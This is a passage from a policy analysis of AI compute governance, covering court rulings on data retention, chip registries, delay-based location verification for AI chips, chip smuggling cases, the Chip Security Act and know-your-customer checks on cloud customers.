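The Court of Justice of the European Union requires a more important goal to justify a measure when the data involved reveal more about people's private lives. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), a French digital-rights group and others challenged French and Belgian laws that made telecoms companies keep records on all their customers. The court ranked protecting national security above fighting serious crime, and fighting serious crime above fighting crime in general.

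| Records kept on every customer | Least weighty goal that can justify them |
|---|---|
| Names and contact details | Fighting crime in general |
| IP addresses, which identify internet connections | Fighting serious crime |
| Traffic and location data: who contacted whom, when and from where | Protecting national security from a serious threat that is present or foreseeable |

At the top level, the court added that orders to keep everyone's traffic and location data must have a time limit and be open to review by a court or independent body. To fight serious crime, a state may require companies to keep such data only for particular groups or places. Automated analysis of everyone's traffic and location data is likewise allowed only when there is a serious threat to national security. The authorities may track people live only if they have good reason to link them to terrorism.

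A second *La Quadrature du Net* judgment, in 2024, concerned a French agency that warned people who shared copyrighted films and music online. Copyright holders collected the IP addresses of file-sharers, and the agency asked internet companies for the matching names. The court allowed this for fighting crime in general, as long as companies store IP addresses separately from other data so that no one can combine them to build a picture of someone's private life. It noted that an IP address may be the only way to identify someone who breaks the law online. But the agency needs independent approval before it again links a repeat offender's name to the works they shared.

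These rulings offer a model for ranking measures separately for each goal, because the same record can be acceptable for one purpose and excessive for another. For compute, this method might let a government collect only anonymous totals for planning, but take continuous readings to verify a treaty limit. The comparison is imperfect because the court was protecting individuals' private lives, whereas much compute data concerns only companies. A government also can't reach the top level just by invoking national security, since it must show that the threat is real.

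### Identity, reach, continuity, restraint and reuse

Names rank lowest on the EU court's scale, but American courts can treat them as highly sensitive. In 2026 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for a group of pregnancy centres resisting a state's demand for its donors' identities. Jenner & Block's *First Choice Women’s Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* notes that such a demand can deter people from associating even if only officials will see the names. Appearing on a donor list reveals a person's belief, whereas a phone company's customer list reveals almost nothing about the people on it. The identification criterion should therefore take account of what a record links the name to. For example, a record that a firm rents chips is less intrusive than a record that it spent March training a model.

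*Chatrie* shows how a search can reach uninvolved people. Google's first response to the warrant covered 19 devices. Officers asked for more data on all of them and cut the list to nine only because Google insisted. According to Justice Jackson's concurring opinion, three of those nine records showed trips to or from places such as homes, a school and a hospital. Compute oversight can also reach uninvolved users, such as a university modelling the climate or a bank testing for fraud. A rule that covers only very large users would exempt most of them.

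The government defended its search by saying officers had looked at only about two hours of Chatrie's movements. The U.S. Supreme Court answered that officers could have picked any two hours from a record that Google updated about every two minutes. Tokson thinks the Court went too far in suggesting that duration never matters, since a single photograph of a house differs from months of filming it. Both views support treating a stored, continuous log of a chip's activity as highly intrusive, even if a regulator promises to consult it rarely.

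Mistakes do more harm when a measure restrains people than when it only observes them. If a monitoring measure wrongly flags a lawful job, someone has to answer questions. A chip that enforces the rules would stop the job after the same mistake, and the customer would lose time and money before anyone reviewed the case.

Google's location service also shows how records collected for one purpose can be used for another. Google collected the data for features such as maps and commuting updates. In 2016 it received its first geofence warrant, a warrant for data on who was near a crime scene. It received 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In 2025 Google moved the records onto users' own devices, and it says it can no longer answer such warrants. A compute measure is similarly harder to misuse if the underlying data stays with the customer and the regulator receives only the answer to a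 fixed question.

### Six criteria for risk reduction

Coverage is the share of the relevant chips, customers or jobs that a measure reaches. The detection rate is the share of violations within that coverage that it catches. A measure that covers 70% of large training runs and detects 90% of the undeclared ones among them would catch 63% of all undeclared runs if those runs were spread evenly. They probably wouldn't be, because people with something to hide will look for places the measure doesn't reach.

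When violations are rare, false alarms can make a measure unusable even if it detects most violations. Suppose cloud providers host 10,000 large jobs a year and ten are undeclared training runs. A classifier with a 90% detection rate finds nine of them. If it also wrongly flags 2% of the other jobs, it raises about 200 false alarms, so about one alarm in 23 is genuine. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, nearly half of the alarms would be genuine.

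Resistance to evasion is how well a measure works against someone trying to defeat it. Lu lists several methods that could defeat checks on cloud customers, including shell companies, stolen identity documents and splitting a project into parts too small to report. The relevant detection rate is the one against the opponent in question, because an ordinary firm avoiding paperwork will try less hard than a government breaking a treaty.

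Readiness runs from measures in use today, through prototypes, to designs on paper. A design on paper reduces no risk yet.

The last criterion is the gain over measures already in force. Suppose existing reports reveal six of ten undeclared runs. A new measure reveals seven, but officials already knew about five of those, so only the two it adds can justify its intrusion. In *Bonta*, California could show no such gain from collecting donor lists in advance.

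Lu identifies a trade-off between limiting intrusiveness and reducing risk. The data a regulator can collect easily and without privacy problems is often not the data that best predicts danger. Chip-hours are easy to count, but a harmless model and a dangerous one can use the same number. A model's purpose and abilities are better indicators of danger, but learning them may require access to the data that customers encrypt.

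How much this matters depends on the goal. A government that wants to know how much AI compute exists, or to hold training below an agreed number of operations, needs only an accurate count. The trade-off matters again when judging whether the goal is worth pursuing, since dangerous models may need far less compute than a limit allows.

### Ranks, not scores

Both scales are ordinal, so they rank measures without showing how far apart they are. There is no common unit for adding the exposure of a customer's name to the interruption of a customer's work. Turning the levels into numbers would only hide this problem, because the totals would depend on an arbitrary choice among sets of numbers that all keep the levels in the same order. Suppose measure A is medium on both identification and continuity, while measure B is low on identification and high on continuity. If low, medium and high are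 scored 1, 2 and 3, the measures tie at 4 points each. With scores of 1, 2 and 5, A looks milder, with 4 points to B's 6. With scores of 1, 4 and 5, B looks milder, with 6 points to A's 8.

Some measures can be compared without weighing one criterion against another. For a given goal, one measure dominates another if it is no worse on any of the twelve criteria and milder on at least one of the six for intrusiveness. The dominated measure fails both the strict and the moderate reading of necessity. For example, two identity checks might differ only in whether the provider keeps the records for two years or ten. If investigators never need records older than two years, the two-year version dominates.

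A measure that dominates another for one goal may not dominate it for a different goal. Suppose one chip reports when a training run passes a limit, and an otherwise identical chip also halts the run. If the goal is to find undeclared runs, the reporting chip dominates, because halting a run burdens the user more and doesn't help find it. If the goal is to hold states to an agreed limit, the reporting chip no longer dominates, because a report may come too late.

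Most pairs of measures have no such clear winner, so the moderate reading needs a procedure. A regulator first decides what counts as adequate for the goal and sets aside every measure that falls short. A measure that fails one risk-reduction criterion cannot make up for it by doing well on another. For example, a highly accurate classifier does nothing about chips it does not cover. The regulator then compares how intrusive the remaining measures are. If one identifies customers and another constantly monitors their machines, the regulator must explain which burden it considers heavier and why, so that a court or the public can challenge the choice.

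## Chip registries and location checks

A chip registry works like the registers many countries keep of cars or firearms. It doesn't record what a chip is used for, so it can help mainly with two of the five goals: stopping the diversion of restricted chips and knowing how much AI compute exists.

### What goes into a registry

A registry of every graphics card would include millions of gamers, so its designers must first decide which chips to leave out. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress that would allow such a registry, covers only chips designed or marketed for data centres. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), by the bill's sponsor, also exempts every chip inside the United States. That exemption suits a bill against smuggling, but a government that wanted to measure total AI compute would have to count the chips in its own country too.

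At the first sale, the chipmaker would register the chip's identifier, the buyer and the delivery address. The seller and buyer should both report each resale, so that officials can compare their accounts. Mismatches in customs records, for example, can point to smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* finds the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

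A registry also needs a rule for chips that break. If an owner could remove a chip from the list just by declaring it scrapped, smugglers would declare working chips scrapped. Officials could prevent this by requiring owners to return broken chips to the manufacturer or destroy them in front of an inspector.

Huizenga's text would let the Commerce Department record each exported chip's location and "current end-user", and demand the necessary information from anyone who designs, makes, sells, guards or distributes the chip. Existing export law's confidentiality rules, which generally keep such information from the public, would apply. But the text does not define "end-user". If the department read the term to include a cloud provider's customers, the registry would list renters as well as owners and burden far more people.

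### How chips leave the record

A registry that relies on reports alone fails when the people reporting lie. In a typical scheme, an approved buyer in a third country takes delivery and re-exports the chips, and nobody updates the record. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, points out that anyone can set up a shell company online within days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators may need years to expose it. One smuggler reportedly used a Malaysian shell company to order 2,400 AI chips, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, then shipped them to China.

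Some schemes fail before the chips move. In a Justice Department case against three people, one defendant had signed a certificate naming a Thai company as the end user of 500 servers. That sale fell through, as had an earlier one in which a company could not verify the Thai end user.

Other schemes allegedly got much further. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* announced that in March 2026 prosecutors had charged three more people with conspiring to divert American-assembled servers to China. Fox News reports that, according to the indictment, the defendants set out thousands of non-working replica servers to deceive the manufacturer's compliance team. An inspector who only counted servers would not have detected the diversion.

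Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents (90% range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute. Publicly alleged cases add up to almost 300,000, and the March indictment accounts for about half of them. Most of the rest involve Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider. It imported at least 136,000 GPUs, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Courts have not ruled on most of these allegations, and some of the missing chips may never have reached China.

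Epoch AI estimated total smuggling from known cases by guessing what share of smuggling becomes known. Its central guess is 25%, within a range of 10% to 80%. It then made a second estimate from the number of resellers in China and the volumes they handle. The medians were 530,000 for the first method and 700,000 for the second. The second method is not fully independent of earlier work because it borrows from the model behind CNAS (2025), which estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. Still, even the low end of Epoch AI's range for the total would fill 14 clusters of 20,000 H100s.

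### How reply time limits distance

Location verification lets officials check a registry entry without visiting the chip. The delay-based method uses trusted servers at known locations, called landmarks. A landmark sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored in its hardware and returns. The signature identifies the chip, and the reply time limits how far the chip can be from the landmark, because no signal travels faster than light. Officials "can rule out that the chip is further away", as the researcher Erich Grunewald puts it in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

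Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the signal has to go out and back, so:

maximum distance in kilometres = 150 × reply time in milliseconds

Suppose the registry lists a chip in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and a landmark server in nearby Singapore receives the chip's reply 4 milliseconds after sending a request. The chip must then be within 600 kilometres of the server. A reply from the Chinese island of Hainan, nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least 13 milliseconds, so the chip cannot be there or anywhere on the Chinese mainland. Signals in optical fibre travel at only about two-thirds of the speed of light, so the chip is probably within about 400 kilometres, but a cautious regulator would use the larger figure in case someone had a faster link.

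A slow reply is much weaker evidence of a chip's location than a fast one. If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 4,500 kilometres away, a range that includes most of China, but it could also be in Johor behind a congested network. A slow reply therefore only justifies further questions, whereas a fast one is enough to clear a chip, because the owner can delay a reply but cannot speed one up.

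Checks near a border need more precision. Hanoi is roughly 130 kilometres from China, so a reply would have to reach a landmark there within about 0.9 milliseconds to rule China out. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is accurate enough to identify the country in most places, but not to tell neighbouring data centres apart. A location check also cannot show who is using the chip.

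IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* compared several methods and found delay-based ones the most promising. Satellite positioning works poorly inside buildings and is easier to fake. Delay-based methods also look inexpensive to deploy. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide. It also explains that Nvidia's chips already have the necessary hardware, so Nvidia would need only a firmware update.

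The weak point is the secret key, because someone who extracted it from a chip in Shenzhen could load it onto a computer in Johor, which would then reply promptly as if it were the chip. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying each GPU by a fingerprint of its hardware instead of a stored key. Their prototype recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. Until such methods mature, delay checks protect better against commercial smugglers than against a government with a well-equipped laboratory.

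### Location software in use

Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) described software that Nvidia had shown privately and that customers could choose to install. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require its tool, Fleet Intelligence, for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States. The company says the tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. 100,000 GPUs would make up less than 2% of the world's AI compute, even if each had the computing power of three H100s.

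Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia gave no start date and did not say what would happen to operators that refuse. The tool relies on signed reports that work only on Nvidia's two newest chip generations, which excludes the H100. That seems to be a limit of this product, since *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports demonstrations of delay-based checks on H100s. The requirement also does not cover buyers other than neoclouds, such as a shell company posing as a manufacturer.

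Fleet Intelligence infers location from server telemetry as well as reply times, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Reply times reveal almost nothing except distance, but detailed telemetry can reveal what kind of work a chip is doing. Under the necessity test, Nvidia or a regulator would have to show that the telemetry identifies diverted chips that signed replies would miss.

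### The Chip Security Act

Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, lead the House bill, H.R. 3447, which dates from May 2025. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, lists Senator Tom Cotton as the lead sponsor of the Senate companion, S. 1705.

Under the version Huizenga offered in June 2026, the Commerce Department would have one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI chips. The mechanism must allow reliable checks on whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a country of concern. The department could accept periodic on-site audits, assurances from a trusted company with continuous control of the chips, delay-based checks, or another method that gives similar confidence. It could also set different rules for different regions and companies.

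This flexibility lets the department choose a mild method where the risk is low, but it makes the bill's effect hard to predict. If officials relied mostly on assurances, the system would again depend on someone's word. The final rule also "may include", but need not, a requirement to tell the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that enforces export controls, when a mechanism cannot confirm that a chip has stayed out of forbidden countries. Companies would first get reasonable time to repair the mechanism or check the chip. That delay would spare BIS many false alarms from broken network links, but it would also give smugglers more time before BIS was alerted.

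The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 on 26 March 2026 (wtfvote.us, *Chip Security Act*). Supporters then tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. According to a July news report reproduced by Senator Banks's office, the Senate version of the defence bill would include it (*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). By mid-October the full House had passed its version, but the Senate's had passed only the Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026).

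Reports from early December differ on how settled the matter is. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico's account that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had "signaled his support" for the chip bills. A day later, Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reported that Scott's approval was the last one needed and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed. On either account, the Chip Security Act was not yet law on 5 December 2026. Congress still had to publish and pass the combined defence bill, whose wording may differ from Huizenga's June text.

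### Objections from industry and the replies

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Foster says Nvidia's representatives disagreed in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) quotes his summary of their reaction: "yeah, of course we can do this." Nvidia did not comment, but its decision to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some customers answers much of the feasibility objection. Stanciuc's *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (2026) reports that Bloomberg described the decision as part of a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls.

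The cybersecurity objection is that any remote function in a chip gives attackers something to exploit. Nvidia's slogan was "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." CNAS, which favours such mechanisms, concedes that the Clipper chip, an earlier government design, had a back door that let officials read private data. But it argues that a delay check can confirm a chip is outside China without access to the user's data or the chip's precise location.

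Huizenga's text of the bill does not clearly ban kill switches. It says that nothing in the section directs the Commerce Department to require one or to seriously undermine a chip's security, and it leaves the department's other legal powers intact. This is weaker than the description in CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which says that the bill "explicitly forbids" back doors, kill switches and spyware.

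Chipmakers also fear that foreign buyers will turn to suppliers whose chips do not report their location. The bill would let the Commerce Department waive its requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and certain other conditions held. CNAS argues that location checks could help exporters, because officials who can see where chips go need fewer blanket restrictions. Huizenga's text asks the department to consider looser export rules for chips that carry a security mechanism. A location check would be the less restrictive option for a buyer who could not otherwise get the chips.

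### Spot checks, sampling and informants

Inspectors can check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If 5% of the chips registered at a site are missing, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, because the chance of picking 60 that are all present is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. The result is almost the same whether the site has 5,000 chips or 100,000. At Megaspeed, Nvidia's count left 37% of the imported GPUs unaccounted for. If a registry had listed all the imported GPUs at Megaspeed's sites, a random sample of ten would have had a 99% chance of including at least one that was missing.

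Inspectors need a registry to sample from, and they must have the selected chips sign a message, since replicas could pass a simple count. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill requires only "periodic" audits. Rehman wants audits to be random or at very short notice, as in nuclear inspections, because owners could otherwise hide the evidence before auditors arrive. The smuggler with 2,400 chips in Malaysia only had to keep them there until the inspectors left.

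A visit intrudes more on a site than a delay check does, because outsiders walk through a building that may hold other customers' machines. But a sampling programme would leave most sites alone for most of the year, while delay checks would reach every covered chip. A regulator choosing between them has to decide whether a large intrusion on a few owners is worse than a small one on all of them.

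The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate passed in May 2026, would instead reward whistleblowers who report export violations. Large smuggling operations need brokers, shippers and technicians, any of whom might report them, and the reward program would collect no information about honest owners. But officials cannot treat a lack of tips as evidence that every chip is in place. Rewards and random visits together might catch most large diversions, and under the EDPS's approach they could count as a single alternative. Delay checks would still have an advantage at remote sites and when chips move soon after an inspection.

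### Keeping a register and inspecting it

Governments can leave records of chip transfers with sellers and owners, or collect them in advance. *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), a US Supreme Court case about hotels, shows why the choice matters. Los Angeles required hotels to record guests' details, such as name, address and vehicle, keep the records for 90 days, and show them to any police officer on demand. Owners who refused could be jailed for up to six months.

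The hotel owners who sued objected to the inspections but did not challenge the duty to keep the register. The Court agreed with them by five votes to four. Before punishing owners for refusing a demand, the city had to give them a chance to have a neutral decision-maker review it. Police could still use an administrative subpoena, which requires no evidence of a crime, and could guard the register in the meantime if they feared tampering. If they needed surprise, they could seek a warrant without telling the owner.

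A chip law that followed this model would require sellers and owners to keep records and let officials demand specific ones, subject to review. Huizenga's bill would instead let the Commerce Department hold the whole record, so an owner would have no chance to contest a particular search of it. The bill also adopts a provision of export law that shields many official decisions from ordinary court review.

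But *Patel* might not protect chip owners. The Court allows inspections without this prior review in a few closely regulated industries, including firearms dealing. It refused to add hotels because running one poses no clear and significant risk to public welfare, but a government could argue that selling restricted AI chips does. Foreign companies that hold chips abroad may have no Fourth Amendment rights. Under a necessity test, one can still ask why officials need a central record if they could request individual records and get an answer within days.

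### Grades with and without location checks

On the intrusiveness scale, where low means mild, location checks mainly raise the grade for continuity.

| Intrusiveness | Registry alone | With location checks |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of information | Low | Low, or medium with telemetry |
| Identification | Medium | Medium |
| Uninvolved users | High | High |
| Continuity | Low | Medium |
| Restraint | Low | Low |
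| Other uses | Medium | Medium, or high if an update can change what the software reports |

Both versions rank high for their effect on uninvolved users because every owner of a covered chip must register, including honest ones. Renters stay outside the system unless officials interpret "end-user" broadly. The low grade for restraint assumes that the check only reports a chip's location. Hardware that stopped a chip from working outside its permitted area would count as on-chip enforcement.

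The grades for risk reduction, where high is better, apply to the goal of stopping diversion.

| Risk reduction | Registry alone | With location checks |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Medium | Medium |
| Detection rate | Low | Medium |
| Few false alarms | High | Medium |
| Resistance to evasion | Low | Medium against smugglers, low against states |
| Readiness | Medium | Medium |
| Gain over existing measures | Low | Medium |

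Coverage is only medium because chips already sold may never enter the registry, and older or offline chips may not support remote checks. The medium grade for detection is based on the physics and on demonstrations rather than on Nvidia's count of covered GPUs, which does not show how many diverted chips its tool would catch. Random inspections would improve detection in either version.

For the second goal, knowing how much AI compute exists, however, location checks would add intrusion but little useful information, unless the government also needed reliable totals for each country. Honest owners will report their chips' locations correctly, and a chip adds the same amount to the world total wherever it is.

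## Identity checks on cloud customers

A chip registry lists owners, but the developers of many large models rent their chips. Customer verification covers those renters. It mainly serves the third goal, keeping barred or malicious customers off rented compute, because a provider can turn away a customer it has identified.

### A banking rule for compute

American banks must identify their customers, check risky ones more closely and report suspicious activity. Microsoft called for similar rules in AI, and *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) later set out a detailed scheme for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The scheme was meant to close a gap in American export controls, which stopped Chinese companies from buying restricted chips but not from renting them.

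A ban on renting to Chinese customers would also have closed the gap, but Egan and Heim proposed identity checks as a milder alternative. They opposed a ban partly because it would push those customers towards other suppliers. They also argued that renting out chips leaves the United States with more control than selling them does. Nobody can recall an exported chip, but a provider can see how much compute a customer uses and cut off access at any time.

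Their scheme has four steps:

1. The government sets a compute floor, below which the full checks do not apply. Egan and Heim suggested starting at the amount used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, which cost an estimated $50 million to train.
2. The provider tracks each customer's chip-hours, with warnings at, say, 50% and 80% of the floor.
3. A customer nearing the floor must identify itself and state in general terms what the compute is for. The provider checks the identity against government registries.
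4. The provider reports customers who match a government "high-risk" profile and refuses those whom the law bars. A customer who reaches the floor without completing the checks loses access.

The high-risk profile could include being on a sanctions list, having unclear funding, requesting far more compute than today's best models need, or having a director who currently works at a research institution in a "country of concern". The last factor would put people in a government file because of where they work, although a match would lead to a report and not automatically to a refusal.

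### What the 2024 proposal would have collected

The Commerce Department published a broader plan in January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). It would have required American cloud providers to verify foreign customers and to report certain training runs. The verification duty came from a 2021 presidential order against foreign hackers, who rent American servers, attack from them and move to new ones before investigators catch up. The reporting duty came from a 2023 order on AI.

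The identity checks had no compute floor. They covered any service that rents out processing, storage or networks on which customers run their own software, including free trials. Providers would have collected at least these details from every customer, American or foreign:

- name and address
- means and source of payment
- email address and telephone number
- the IP addresses used to reach or manage the account.

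Providers would also have collected the details of each company's beneficial owners, the individuals who own at least 25% of it or exercise substantial control over it. But they would have had to verify identities only for foreign customers and foreign owners. The department wanted Americans' details because a provider cannot tell who is foreign without asking everyone. It invited comments on a milder version, in which providers would delete the data once they had established that only Americans owned and used an account.

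The department left out national identification numbers because it concluded that checking them would be unduly burdensome and was not needed to verify identity. Egan and Heim's list includes them, as well as home addresses, dates and places of birth, and the names of directors and senior managers. If the department was right, a court applying a necessity test could ask why the longer list is needed. Egan and Heim could answer that they would require this information from far fewer people, and only where the stakes are highest.

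The provider would have kept the records for two years after a customer last used or closed the account, and only staff who needed them would have had access. The department chose that period so that police could still identify the customer if an attack came to light later. Officials would normally have received only a description of the provider's procedures and a yearly certificate, in which the provider had to report how often it had failed to verify a foreign customer. This arrangement resembles the part of the Los Angeles hotel rules that the owners in *Patel* did not challenge.

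### Refusing a customer

Each provider would have had to write its own rules for customers it could not verify, covering when to refuse an account, whether a customer could use the service while checks continued, and when to close an existing account. The rules would also have had to include redress for legitimate customers who failed the checks or whose identities had been stolen.

The Commerce Secretary would have had a separate power to restrict or forbid accounts for particular foreigners, or for customers from a whole country, after finding a pattern of malicious use. Before using it against a particular person or company, the Secretary would have had to consider legitimate business uses and whether anything short of a restriction would be enough. The second requirement amounts to the least-restrictive-means test, though not under that name.

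Resellers, which buy cloud capacity and rent it to others, would have had to run the same checks. If a provider had evidence that a foreign reseller was not doing so, the provider would have had 30 days to end the relationship. However, the definition of an American provider did not include foreign subsidiaries.

### Reporting what a model might do

The second duty would have required a provider to tell the department when a foreign customer's rental could allow the customer to train a large model that might help with cyberattacks or other malicious activity online. The provider would have reported the customer's identifying details and the existence of the training run.

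Reporting customers to the government is more intrusive than checking their identity, because the government receives a customer's name without having to request it or suspect the customer of anything. The report also links the name to an activity. The fact that a firm rents servers is rarely secret, but its plan to train a large model may be one of its most valuable secrets.

The reporting trigger is also a problem because a provider would have had to predict a model's capabilities before the model existed. The Bureau of Industry and Security listed capabilities such as finding software vulnerabilities, selecting targets and generating disinformation. A provider that had reason to know of a reportable training run and didn't report it also risked civil or criminal penalties, and the definition of knowledge included wilful avoidance of the facts. A cautious provider would have reported too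 many customers or started asking them more intrusive questions.

The department planned to publish technical conditions defining which models counted, possibly including an amount of training compute. If compute had been the only condition, providers could have applied it using billing records. That would have removed most of the guesswork and reduced the constitutional doubts about making providers judge a model's capabilities.

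### From customer checks to chip licences

President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the training-run duty. The department does not appear to have finalized the identity checks either. In June 2026, two members of Congress were still trying to close the rental gap. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) quotes one of them, Josh Gottheimer, on adversaries "simply renting what they can't buy." Their bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department.

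Voluntary reporting is much less intrusive than checking every foreign account, and it fits the rule that a company that chooses to look is not searching on the government's behalf. But a provider that has never verified its customers may not recognise a barred one, and it loses revenue if it does recognise one. Another bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would go further by extending export-control law to remote access.

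The United States also makes customer checks a condition of some chip exports. Since January 2026, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it has considered exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case instead of presuming refusal. To qualify, an exporter must describe how the buyer will screen remote users and keep out barred ones, such as military users. The exporter must also list intended remote customers located in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered there. A buyer that rents out the chips must promise not to pass model weights trained on them to undisclosed users without permission.

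The Bureau of Industry and Security expected about 100 more licence applications a year as a result. The checks therefore reach few buyers but demand a great deal from them, since a foreign company must give the US government a list of its own customers. In return, the buyer avoids the old presumption of refusal, which still applies without the checks.

A second rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, aims to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions through data centres in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) attributes this long-standing gap to the bureau's advice, given in 2009 and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over the cloud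 was not subject to export controls.

The new rule still regulates chips, not rentals as such. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone exporting or transferring advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to certain companies. These companies, or their ultimate parents, are headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

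The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of the chips' combined speed. The most powerful chip eligible under the January rule scores just under 21,000, so it takes a little over 570 of them to reach the threshold. Linked data centres are counted together, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading the work over several of them. To know whether it is above the threshold, an operator must find out where its customers' parent companies are based. The rule therefore makes some customer verification unavoidable in practice, and Morrison Foerster advises operators to review how they vet customers.

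### How many people each design reaches

The number of customers checked varies widely between designs. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, 400,000 of them foreign, and 50 customers large enough to train a model on the scale of GPT-4.

| Design | Accounts that must give details | Accounts the provider must verify |
|---|---|---|
| Every account | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Foreign accounts, as in the 2024 proposal | 1,000,000 | 400,000 |
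| Customers above a compute floor | 50 | 50 |

If each of the 50 customers had to name 20 owners, directors and managers, the compute floor would require identifying 1,000 people, compared with at least 400,000 under the 2024 proposal. These figures are invented, but the gap would be large at any big provider, because few customers can spend $50 million on one project. Egan and Heim expected the floor to catch only a handful of models in 2023. They also expected most customers to be far below it or clearly above it.

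That number will rise if the threshold stays fixed, because training runs keep growing. Egan and Heim wanted the threshold reviewed regularly, then lowered if better algorithms let developers do more with less compute, or raised if society learns to manage the risks.

The November 2026 threshold is far lower than a GPT-4-sized floor. If 570 chips each ran a third faster than the H100s in the earlier rental example, they would take a little over a year to perform 10²⁵ operations. But the rule mainly burdens customers linked to particular countries, and it depends on where companies are headquartered, not on the nationality of individual users.

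Whether a compute floor is adequate depends on whom the government wants to keep out. A barred company that wants to train a leading model needs thousands of chips for months, so its rental would still exceed the floor. A hacker may need only one cheap server, and any floor high enough to exempt ordinary customers would exempt the hacker too. The 2024 proposal was broad because it was aimed at hackers, and the same breadth would be hard to defend as a way of overseeing advanced AI.

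Egan and Heim suggested combining the two, with light checks on all accounts and full checks on those above the floor. This saves effort on full checks, but people still can't rent a server without giving a name, which is the main privacy drawback of the broad design.

### Objections and replies

The Commerce Department received 21 comments when it first consulted on identity checks in 2021. Many commenters supported wide record-keeping, but some predicted that the rule would fail because skilled hackers can avoid verification. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), by the technology policy think tank ITIF, shared the goal of the later proposal but likewise called its measures ineffective. The department's answer was to let providers design checks around their own risks and update them every year. Such checks may help against careless offenders, but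 this answer does not establish that they would stop determined ones.

Most commenters also worried about cost. The department replied that many providers already collected most of the data, and commenters reported that providers normally require an email address and a means of payment. Verifying the data costs more than collecting it. American financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion complying with financial-crime rules in 2022, according to Egan and Heim. They argue that a high compute threshold would avoid such a burden by limiting the checks to a few large providers and customers.

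Some companies feared losing foreign customers to foreign cloud providers. The department promised to weigh competitive harm before it restricted any country or person, but that promise does not address customers who leave because they dislike the checks themselves. Egan and Heim accept that the United States could drive away privacy-conscious customers if it acts alone, and recommend that it persuade its allies to adopt the same rules.

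The civil liberties objection is that identity checks remove anonymity. A journalist or dissident abroad who rents a small American server has good reason not to leave a name or payment record, and the 2024 proposal would have required both. Its defenders can point out that the records stay with the provider, and that the European Court of Human Rights accepted a ban on anonymous mobile phones in *Breyer*. Keeping IP addresses is harder to defend, because the EU's top court generally requires a stronger reason for this than for keeping names. Checking only customers who rent large amounts of compute would remove the objection almost entirely, because a dissident's website doesn't need thousands of AI chips.

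### What a verified name leaves out

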